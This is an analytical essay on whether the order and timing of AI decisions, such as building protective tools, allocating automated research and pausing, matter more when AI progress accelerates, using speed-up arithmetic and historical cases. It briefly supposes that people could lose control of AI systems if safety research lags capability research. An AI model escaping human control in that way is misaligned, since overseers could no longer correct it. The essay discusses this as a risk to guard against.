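# Does the timing of AI decisions matter more when AI progress speeds up?

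## What the claim says and which decisions it concerns

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI development so much that what used to be a year's progress will take only weeks. Several of them conclude that the order and timing of decisions about AI will matter more than they used to. If progress runs thirteen times faster and a protective tool arrives four weeks late, the AI systems it should guard against will have improved during the delay by as much as they used to in a year.

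In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, calculate how much AI progress could speed up. They find that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI systems took over all AI research and development (R&D), returns to research held at recent estimates and no other bottleneck emerged. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They add that the order in which advances arrive could make matters worse, for instance if models able to help with biological weapons came before adequate safeguards against misuse.

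*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the clearest case that timing matters more when AI progress speeds up. It gives two reasons. While AI improves quickly, a small gap in time is a large gap in capability, so a tool that keeps up with the newest systems can do far more than one that lags them by months. A small speed-up can also change the order in which two capabilities arrive, so that the protective one comes before the dangerous one. The essay accepts that markets will supply most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and that nobody is likely to bring a key application forward by decades. It may be possible to speed up commercially obvious products by a few weeks or months, and tools with weak commercial demand by many months or even years. The argument therefore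 depends on gains as small as a few weeks mattering a lot.

The argument applies in a weak form when AI progress is twice as fast as before and in a strong form when it is fifty times as fast, so it does not require a year of progress to fit into weeks. It is therefore important to know what the multiplier measures.

### What counts as a year of progress

A speed-up factor is how many times faster progress is than in a stated earlier period. If a year's progress happens in some number of weeks, the factor is 52 divided by that number. The last column of the table applies the factor to a head start, which is the calendar time by which one actor or tool is ahead of another.

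| Pace | Speed-up factor | What a three-week head start is worth at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| A year in 26 weeks | 2 | 6 weeks |
| A year in about 5 weeks | 10 | 30 weeks |
| A century in a decade | 10 on average | 30 weeks on average |
| A year in 4 weeks | 13 | 39 weeks |
| A year in 1 week | 52 | 3 years |

The phrase "century in a decade" comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) and refers to progress in science, technology and ideas generally, not only in AI. The tenfold speedup it implies is an average over the decade. If progress accelerates during that time, the speedup is well below tenfold in the early years and above tenfold in the later ones.

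A speed-up factor is hard to interpret without its baseline. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but reports differ on what period "before" covers. The METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the latest twelve months with the previous twelve. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's own safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, uses a third baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.

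The size of a speedup depends on the baseline. Chan and colleagues measure their tenfold increase from today's pace. If that is already double the 2024 pace, their scenario is a twentyfold increase on 2024, and a year of progress at the 2024 pace would take under three weeks.

Then there is the question of what to measure. The commonest measure of overall progress is effective compute. Developers improve a model partly by spending more computation on training it, and partly by finding better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Anthropic has sometimes called such methods compute multipliers. Effective compute is the product of the two:

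effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute for leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better training algorithms contribute a gain of about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, contribute roughly another threefold, according to an informal Anthropic estimate. These three factors multiply to about fortyfold a year.

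Since these quantities multiply, a speed-up factor compares growth rates, not levels. If a quantity grows fortyfold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows fortyfold in six months, not eightyfold in a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the doubling time of effective training compute at about three months. A speed-up factor of 13 would shorten that to about a week.

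One laboratory can have several speed-up factors at once, because the sources of its progress can speed up by different amounts. By the figures above, a normal year brings 0.65 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth from extra training compute and 0.95 from better methods, for a total of 1.6. If the total doubles to 3.2 while training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply 2.55, so they have to arrive about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate for a doubled overall pace is 2.5 to 3 times.

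Labour uplift, the number of times faster researchers work with AI than without it, has to be higher still. Researchers must test their ideas, and tests need computing power that AI assistance does not supply. Cotra uses a simple model of the kind economists call Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute fixed, doubling the left side takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of around 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

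So a factor of 2 for overall progress, nearly 3 for compute multipliers and 10 or more for labour can all describe the same company in the same month. Someone who hears that researchers work ten times faster and concludes that a year of progress now takes five weeks would overstate that company's pace fivefold. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and read a figure for overall progress as one for productivity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times faster, and they warn that this is a much bigger effect than employees becoming 1.7 times more productive.

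It is uncertain, though, how much a given increase in labour speeds up progress. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa guessed that a labour uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double overall R&D. That is just below the range Cotra reaches before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. The underlying survey data are also weak. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a staff survey of this sort mostly captures "vibes" and does not clearly correspond to any particular notion of uplift.

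Counts of code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa cautions against reading this as eight times as much research, because AI-written code may be wordier and much of it may be low-value code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. OpenAI's figures also suggest that code output can grow faster than research. Grendel1209 (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the charts in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed code per contributor rising about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI had cautioned in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with its counts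 of code and experiments.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids these problems by measuring only what models can do. It combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one scale, so progress can be measured in points per year. Anthropic keeps an internal version, and METR's published estimate is based on it. The index also makes it easy to convert one model's lead over another into time. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), calculated in *dprkay's Shortform* that at the recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version, a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two models amounts to three weeks. At half that pace, the same gap would have amounted to six weeks.

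The index does not show whether a score rose because a company bought more chips or because its AI systems invented better methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that public benchmarks in general are informative about capabilities but cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The idea behind the forecast dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument for this feedback loop included no rate, so it gives no basis for predicting whether the explosion would take years or weeks.

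In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast how much AI progress could speed up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as people across the board.) Aschenbrenner's baseline was that better algorithms had been adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. He then imagined the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated researchers and forecast that they would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less. This forecast already included a large discount for bottlenecks, above all the shortage of computing power for experiments. He expected a million times more research effort to make progress only ten times faster, perhaps by 2028.

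Aschenbrenner's factor of ten applies only to algorithmic progress, not to AI progress as a whole. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, total progress rises from about 1.15 orders of magnitude a year to 5.65, a factor of roughly five. A year of overall progress at the old rate would then take ten or eleven weeks, rather than the five weeks a tenfold speedup would imply.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later divided Good's loop into three loops with different delays. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the time it takes to train a new leading model, about three months. It can improve chip designs, which take many months to reach the factory and be mass-produced. AI and robots can also build more chip factories, which takes years. Forecasts of a year's progress in weeks rely on the software loop because only its delays are short enough.

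### Four kinds of sequencing decision

A sequencing decision is a choice about order or timing. The claim concerns four such decisions: what to build first, whom to give it to first, which research to automate first, and when to pause.

A developer whose models are becoming good at biology can first build either a screening system that helps stop malicious customers from ordering the ingredients of a new pandemic virus or a general design assistant for laboratories. Forethought lists pathogen screening among the tools worth hurrying. It suggests collecting specialised training data and building the user interface early, so that such tools can launch as soon as the underlying models are good enough. A team can usually make these preparations without anyone else's agreement.

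Who gets access first is a separate choice, since the same product can reach different people at different times. A company with a model that finds security holes could give it to the people who maintain hospital software a month before it goes on general sale, so they can fix the holes first. Early access can also do harm. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want frontier AI to stay available to many parties, within and across countries.

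Once AI systems do research, someone has to decide what they work on, because the chips they run on are scarce. A laboratory might assign its first thousand automated researchers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, or to making the next model more capable. OpenAI says that one of its reasons for building an automated researcher is the prospect of automating safety and alignment research. Commercial pressure may well lead laboratories to put other research first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that an actor who simply wants fast progress would start with the improvements that have the shortest delays, which are in software, especially refinements to models that are already trained.

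Company leaders tie a pause more directly to speed than any other choice. A laboratory might, for example, stop training stronger models once its current one can do its researchers' jobs, and use the time to test that model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Decoder, the company had earlier written that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, call a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent" if AI systems that can replace human AI researchers are coming in 2027. Unlike building a protective tool, a pause tends to need other people's consent, and a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival.

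All four decisions assume that someone is in a position to choose well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Sceptics of the timing claim can accept this and still disagree with its supporters on three questions: how fast AI progress is and will become, how long it takes others to catch up with the first tool or the first user, and how well people can judge the right order when they have weeks to do what once took them a year.

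## The case that timing matters more when progress is fast

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in a Forethought essay on AI tools that when progress is fast, a few weeks can make a large difference in capability or change whether a danger arrives before the protection against it. Both effects require that people can make a tool available sooner.

### Why a few weeks could be worth more

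The claim about capability is close to arithmetic, as the earlier table of head starts showed. In a podcast with her colleague Fin Moorhouse, which she later posted as a rough transcript, Vaintrob imagined a suite of treaty-negotiation tools that would normally get its next improvement in a month. Diplomats would lose little by waiting if progress were slow, but if it were fast, the improvement could be huge and they might badly want it a month early. She thinks this holds even if the next general-purpose model makes the tools obsolete, provided the boost comes when people need it.

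A larger gap in capability is worth more only if the extra capability helps with a problem that is pressing that month. For example, a better tool for negotiating treaties doesn't help if the negotiators do not meet until next spring.

Even a small boost to one capability can matter a great deal if it changes which of two capabilities arrives first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt pair capabilities that reduce risk with the corresponding ones that generate it, such as automated safety research with automated research into making AI more capable. They write that if safety research is automated early enough relative to capability research, safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems. If it is automated too late, people might lose control of those systems. Capabilities arrive gradually, which makes the order less clear-cut, but a boost that changes the order can still be worth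 far more than one that falls just short.

Fast progress also brings more pairs of capabilities close enough together for a team to reverse their order. If progress speeds up by a factor of 13, capabilities that would have arrived up to 13 months apart arrive within a month of each other. A team that can bring a tool forward by a month can then reverse the order of any of these pairs, rather than only those that were originally less than a month apart. This is probably the best reason to think that timing matters more when progress is fast, although it assumes that the team can still gain a whole month.

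History offers some support for the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Sources document inoculation against smallpox in China from 1549, and people there may have practised it centuries earlier.

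But Sandberg thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive largely because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. AI capabilities are less independent. One new general-purpose model can make both an attack and the matching defence feasible on the same day, and the order then depends on how long each side takes to use the model to build a working attack or defence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus most of their proposals on that interval.

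### How to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob describes a pipeline in which a developer trains a model with some underlying ability, someone turns the model into a system that does a particular task well, someone builds a product around the system, and people start using it. She estimates that the underlying ability often exists months before anyone has a usable product. Preparing the later stages in advance can remove part of that delay.

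Part of the preparation is collecting data. To train a model to make forecasts, a developer needs dated records, so that the developer can check the model's predictions against what happened. Famous events are poor material because they are usually in the model's training data already. Vaintrob suggests obscure ones, such as developments in a small city that other sources do not track. In their essay, she and Cotton-Barratt also propose collecting examples of mistaken decisions, for tools that help people avoid them, and researchers' working notes, for tools that automate research. A good way to score performance can matter as much as the data, because a model can then practise and improve without a person judging each attempt.

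Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, break a task into steps or check its own work. Vaintrob recalls a 2023 paper from Epoch AI which found that scaffolding, better prompts and extra training on a task could fairly easily be worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. If effective compute grows about fortyfold a year, as the estimates above imply, these improvements give a head start of roughly five to eleven months on that task.

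Once AI systems do much of the research, how chips are allocated matters too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want advocates to win over company leaders and governments early, so that protective applications are among the first to receive large amounts of automated research.

The remaining issue is adoption, since people may not trust a tool, may find it hard to use, or may work for an institution whose privacy rules forbid it. The essay recommends better interfaces, trusted brands and preparation inside the institutions that will need the tools. Vaintrob raises adoption as a worry several times in the conversation, and suggests building tools for specific decision-makers who already want help.

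These proposals are plausible, but they rest mostly on descriptions of how a boost would work, with few measurements of actual boosts. Moorhouse was sceptical about cybersecurity, where AI companies can already spend heavily and the people who care most about catastrophic risk are a tiny part of a large industry. Vaintrob answered that governments and biotechnology companies invest too little in security. Moorhouse also suggested that it might be hard to speed up the tools themselves but possible to get more people to use them. Vaintrob was unsure, but said she probably did not think the tools were especially hard to speed up. Market forces and obsolescence could still erase many boosts.

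### Why speed up protection instead of slowing danger

The proposal belongs to an older strategy, which Nick Bostrom (2002) called differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. The strategy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought a ban probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

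In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons for concentrating on speeding up protection. First, it provokes less opposition than delaying a technology. Delay harms the people who want the technology, so a campaign for it is bound to be somewhat adversarial, whereas almost everyone can support a tool for detecting epidemics. Second, speeding up protection is easier, because a single developer can create a technology, but preventing one takes restraint from everyone who could build it. If one investor or company holds back, another may take its place.

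Sandberg connects this asymmetry to what he and other researchers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that twenty laboratories independently decide whether to release something dangerous, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. By the same calculation, a protective tool has about a 64 percent chance of finding a backer if each of twenty funders independently has a 5 percent chance of seeing its value.

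His survey of past bans gives a more mixed picture than the formula. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when developers can work in small, cheap settings, when the incentives are strong and when many parties are involved. Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which makes restrictions easier to enforce, but a great many people want the results. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing down belongs in the portfolio but is less promising and less neglected than building protective tools.

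Faster progress probably strengthens the case for favoring protective tools over agreements to delay. An agreement takes time to negotiate. If AI progress speeds up by a factor of 13 and diplomats work no faster, a year of talks allows as much progress as 13 years did at the old pace. A team building a protective tool does not have to wait for those talks to finish.

The strategy requires people to know which technologies are protective. Sandberg recounts that Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design the stealth bomber. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge similar doubts about some of the tools they favour. Tools that help groups coordinate could help a small clique seize power, and tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier. They also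 accept that automating research in one field may help to automate others, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. In such cases they would weigh the harm of a faster timeline against the benefit of having the tool early.

### What keeps its old pace

The argument so far treats faster AI progress as a uniform speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if every historical process sped up by the same factor, the same events would just happen sooner. They think fast technological progress would change the course of history because it would be uneven. In particular, people would still think, learn and talk to each other at about the speed they do now.

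MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by compressing the last century's events into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also reverse the comparison by imagining that technology advances at its normal pace but everyone on Earth is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

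Institutions follow their own schedules, which can delay urgent decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been partly responsible. If progress were 13 times faster, more than six months of progress at the older pace would happen during a 15-day notice period.

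Research would speed up unevenly as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields where reasoning and simulation are enough, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Drug development and high-energy physics would accelerate less because they need slow or expensive experiments. This affects whether dangers arrive before the protections against them. If attackers can work out a harmful design mostly by computation and defenders need a medicine that has passed clinical trials, faster AI helps the attackers more.

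### Short periods with long legacies

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period when timing matters unusually much. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect some outcome. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, powerful actors have more options, and their choices restrict later ones. France, for example, spent some years without a settled side of the road for vehicles. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of Europe.

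Capoccia and Kelemen set no maximum length for a juncture in weeks or years. They require it to be brief compared with the process it sets off. A decade can count as a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. They also suggest a score for how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. The ratio of T₁ to T₀ measures what they call temporal leverage. They take its logarithm so that events in the distant past do not automatically get the highest scores. They offer the score to clarify disputes about turning points and do not expect historians to calculate it.

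Under this formula, faster AI progress raises the stakes of a decision only if the legacy shrinks proportionally less than the juncture. For a ten-year juncture with a hundred-year legacy, the logarithm is 2.3. If fast progress shortens the juncture to nine months and the legacy still lasts a century, the logarithm rises to 4.9 and the score roughly doubles. If the legacy also shrinks thirteenfold, to less than eight years, the score does not change. A constitution or a treaty adopted during rapid AI progress might well last for decades, but a standard for AI software might last only until the next generation of models, in which case choosing it during a fast period would matter no more than before.

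The score also requires a rise in probability, which speed alone does not produce. Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a cause that has been building up for a long time crosses a threshold. Change at a tipping point can be rapid even though nobody's decisions at that moment have any special influence. An intelligence explosion might be a tipping point if it follows from decades of growth in computing power. It would be a critical juncture only if companies, governments or others could steer it in different directions during those months.

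Capoccia and Kelemen insist that anyone who claims to have found a critical juncture should say which institution it concerns, since upheaval in one part of a political system often leaves other parts untouched. They also argue that a critical juncture can end without change, contrary to a common assumption, because people may seriously consider an alternative and then keep what they had. If a government nearly hands control of its nuclear weapons to an AI system during a crisis and then decides against it, that decision could matter as much as any reform.

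### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes feasible at some level on an index of AI progress, and a protective tool becomes feasible 7 points higher. If the index rises 14 points a year, the tool becomes feasible six months after the capability. If progress then becomes thirteen times faster, the index rises 182 points a year and the gap is two weeks.

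Now let a team bring the tool forward by one month, and let hospitals or other users need three months to adopt it. In general,

delay = original gap ÷ speed-up factor + adoption lag − boost

The table gives the time between the arrival of the danger and the use of the protective tool.

| | Original pace | Thirteen times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No boost, immediate adoption | 6 months late | 2 weeks late |
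| One-month boost, immediate adoption | 5 months late | about 2 weeks early |
| No boost, three-month adoption lag | 9 months late | about 3½ months late |
| One-month boost, three-month adoption lag | 8 months late | about 2½ months late |

With immediate adoption, the one-month boost reverses the order once the speed-up factor exceeds 6. With a three-month adoption lag, it doesn't reverse the order at any speed-up factor, because the lag alone is longer than the boost. At a factor of 13, the boost reverses the order only if the team also cuts the adoption lag to about 16 days. At that pace, nearly all of the delay comes from adoption, so most of the effort should go into shortening the adoption lag.

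The example assumes that attackers can use the dangerous capability immediately. If they also need three months to organise, the two lags cancel out and the one-month boost works again. Whether the boost works therefore depends on how much longer defenders take than attackers.

Faster progress can also turn a safe order of events into a dangerous one, even if nobody delays the protective tool or does anything else wrong. Suppose the tool becomes feasible six months before the danger, and users again need three months to adopt it. At the original pace, they are protected three months before the danger arrives. At 13 times that pace, the tool becomes feasible only two weeks before the danger, but users still need three months to adopt it, so they are protected about two and a half months too late.

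### If everything speeds up equally

The example divides the gap between the two capabilities by 13 but leaves the team's boost at a full month, an assumption a sceptic should question. If the boost shrinks by the same factor, it is worth a little over two days, and the tool arrives about 12 days late instead of 14. The team has then removed a sixth of the delay, the same fraction as when it reduced six months to five.

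There is good reason to expect many boosts to be worth less time when progress is faster. If the gain in a model's performance on a task from better scaffolding and extra training was worth five to eleven months at the older pace, the same gain is worth about 12 to 26 days when progress is 13 times as fast. Preparatory work such as cleaning data may also be worth less time, since AI systems could by then do a month of it in two days.

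Toby Ord makes a related point about progress in general in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines moving all of civilisation's progress ahead by a year. If progress itself brings about humanity's end, such as through a sufficiently destructive invention, the end also comes a year sooner. He compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Ord is discussing a single step forward and not a lasting change of pace, but in both cases the order of events can change only if some areas advance relative to others.

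Faster progress also shortens the time people are exposed to a danger. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the vulnerable period between the arrival of dangerous self-replicating machines and the arrival of adequate defences. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that postponing superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe, but also gives risks from other sources more time to accumulate.

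The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a convenient formula for exposure. If a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate that adds up to H over some period, the probability that it happens in that period is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose the danger in the worked example has a hazard of 0.05 a month until the protective tool arrives, and users adopt the tool immediately. Six months without protection give a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, and a one-month boost reduces this to 22 percent, a gain of about 4 percentage points. At a speed-up factor of 13, the unprotected period is two weeks and the chance is only 2.3 percent. Even a boost that makes the protection arrive before the danger can then gain no more than 2.3 points, so timing matters less than it did at the slower pace.

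This result holds only if attacks are no more frequent than before. If attackers also work thirteen times faster, the hazard rises to 0.65 a month, and two weeks without protection are as dangerous as six months used to be. The table shows how much the boost lowers the probability of catastrophe at a speed-up factor of 13. At the original pace, the boost lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

| | Boost is still one month | Boost shrinks to about two days |
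|---|---|---|
| Hazard per month unchanged | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Hazard per month thirteen times higher | 26 points | 4 points |

The sceptic is right that when everything speeds up equally, the boost is still worth the same 4 points. The timing claim holds most strongly when danger speeds up and the boost keeps its length. Some boosts should keep their length. If a hospital trains its staff and signs its contracts before a security tool exists, it removes weeks of delay that faster AI progress would not have shortened. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest investing where automation will come late, such as in work that needs human input or experiments on living things. They are responding to the worry that cheap AI labour will make today's investments easy to replicate, but their suggestion applies equally well to the sceptic's objection.

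Safety research may not keep up either. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the hazard from its models, and the most advanced model requires nearly six halvings. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. At that rate, a laboratory could complete about six halvings in 18 months. If the same advances in capability took six weeks and safety research did not speed up, it could complete only about half a halving, lowering the hazard by less than 30 percent.

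Shorter exposure also does little against harm that comes quickly. Gan separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The second danger depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes, so faster progress does not reduce it. Faster progress also does not help against an attacker who is ready to use a new capability on the day it becomes available. Protection has to be in place before that day, because the victims are harmed whether it would have come two weeks or six months later.

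Some harm is also permanent. Bostrom warned that once many people share a secret or a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. If someone steals a dangerous model or releases a pathogen in the two weeks before a defensive tool arrives, the tool cannot undo the theft or the release. By contrast, a two-week gap in fraud detection mostly means two weeks of fraud, and victims who would once have waited six months for protection are better off, unless the fraudsters have sped up too.

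## The case that small differences in timing wash out

Someone can accept that a month is worth more when AI progress is fast and still doubt that anyone can gain a month and keep it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede much of this in the appendices to their Forethought essay, where they write that it is generally hard to give an application a strong and long-lasting boost. The market might have done the work anyway, later automation may make the work trivial to copy, or new AI systems may make it irrelevant.

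### How an early effort can come to nothing

Suppose a charity pays ten engineers to build an AI tool that spots fraudulent bank transfers. Fraud costs banks money, so a software company would probably have built a similar tool, perhaps three months later. The charity then makes the tool available at most three months sooner, and the gain is smaller if the company notices the charity's tool and moves its own engineers to another product. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that the market will return such an application to the path it would have followed anyway unless the charity keeps paying.

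Even work that no company would have done can become cheap to repeat. A team might pay experts $1 million to label records of past decisions that went wrong. If AI halves the cost of such work every four months, a latecomer can do it for $125,000 after one year and for about $2,000 after three. If progress is 13 times as fast, the cost falls to about $2,000 in under three months. The early team can use the records in the meantime, but it has no lasting lead.

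The appendices illustrate irrelevance with machine translation, where deep learning made the previous generation of tools obsolete. A programmer who had spent years tuning an older system could reuse little of that work. Scaffolding written for one AI model can also become obsolete, because it may not work with the next model or the next model may do the task well without it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply, as Vaintrob did about treaty tools, that a short-lived boost can still be vital at the right moment. But it is hard to time a boost for that moment. If a serious epidemic begins about once in thirty years, a warning system that arrives two months early has roughly a 1 in 180 chance of being in place for the start of an epidemic it would otherwise have missed. The reply is much stronger for dangers that people can partly foresee, such as AI systems able to automate AI research.

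They answer market substitution by choosing applications that the market neglects. They add that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that a successful tool can demonstrate demand, so that companies add to the early effort instead of cancelling it out. How much the delay helps depends on whether it shrinks as AI speeds up. If investors still need a year to respond while AI progresses 13 times faster, the early tool keeps its lead for what used to be 13 years of progress. If they use AI to respond within a month, the lead lasts for only about one year of progress at the old pace. Neglect is also an ambiguous sign. The market undersupplies epidemic warnings because most of the people they protect never pay for them, which is a good reason for a charity to step in, but it also undersupplies some tools because nobody wants to use them.

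To avoid obsolescence, they recommend aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and preferring high-quality datasets to improvements that suit only one model. Machine translation supports their advice about datasets, since collections of sentences paired with their translations helped to train the older statistical systems and then the deep-learning systems that replaced them.

### Whether pioneers keep their lead

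Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also hope that some early gains will compound. Management researchers have studied a commercial version of this idea for decades, asking whether the first company in a market keeps an advantage over later entrants.

In 1988, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery sorted the possible sources of first-mover advantage into three groups. A pioneer may stay ahead in technology because it has had more practice. It may take scarce assets, such as the best sites or distribution channels, before rivals can. Its customers may find it costly or risky to switch suppliers. Until 1988, business schools and consultants had taught "be first" almost as a law, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*.

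Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2007 that fast change tends to disable the advantages of entering a market early. They restated the argument in *Entry-Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013), which distinguishes the pace of technology from the pace of the market and holds that early entrants do best when both evolve smoothly. When technology changes quickly, a latecomer can offer a better product built on the newer version while the pioneer is still committed to the old one. When the market grows quickly, a latecomer can recruit customers who have no supplier yet, so it doesn't have to win any from the pioneer.

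Fosfuri and colleagues review some studies that fit this account. One found no first-mover advantage in security software, which they call a turbulent industry. Another found that early entry into the hard-disk industry helped only technologically strong companies, and that weak pioneers survived less often than other companies, including late entrants.

The most direct test comes from mobile telephony. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) covers 65 operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008, when third-generation (3G) networks replaced second-generation ones. The pioneer was the first operator in each country, or the first two if they entered within six months of each other. Before 3G, pioneers had an advantage of 4.44 percentage points in profit margin and 1.39 points in market share, adjusted for each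 operator's results in the previous period. With 3G, the profit advantage fell to 1.58 points and the market share advantage to 1.27.

UCLA Anderson Review reports that pioneers' advantages in profit and market share both disappeared, but in the figures from Gomez and colleagues, pioneers lost almost two thirds of their edge in profit and less than a tenth of their edge in market share. Fast market growth also reduced their edge in market share, but had no clear effect on their edge in profit. The study covers a single change of technology, which every operator could adopt and which regulators and suppliers had prepared for years. It is decent evidence that a new generation of technology erodes early leads, but weak evidence about what happens when a new generation arrives every few weeks.

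The size of the usual first-mover advantage is also unclear. A 1997 review by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that 54 of 66 published tests favoured pioneers. But studies that measured success by market share were far more likely to get that result. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded those studies, along with some other designs they distrusted, no advantage remained. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis had shown in 1993 that nearly half of all pioneers failed and were forgotten, so researchers often mistook a surviving follower for the pioneer. Lieberman now says that, on balance, first movers "don't do well".

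However, Giachetti and Balzano (2026) argue that companies are slower to copy a rival during a technological transition because they do not know which innovations will fail. If so, a pioneer may keep its lead longest while the technology is least settled.

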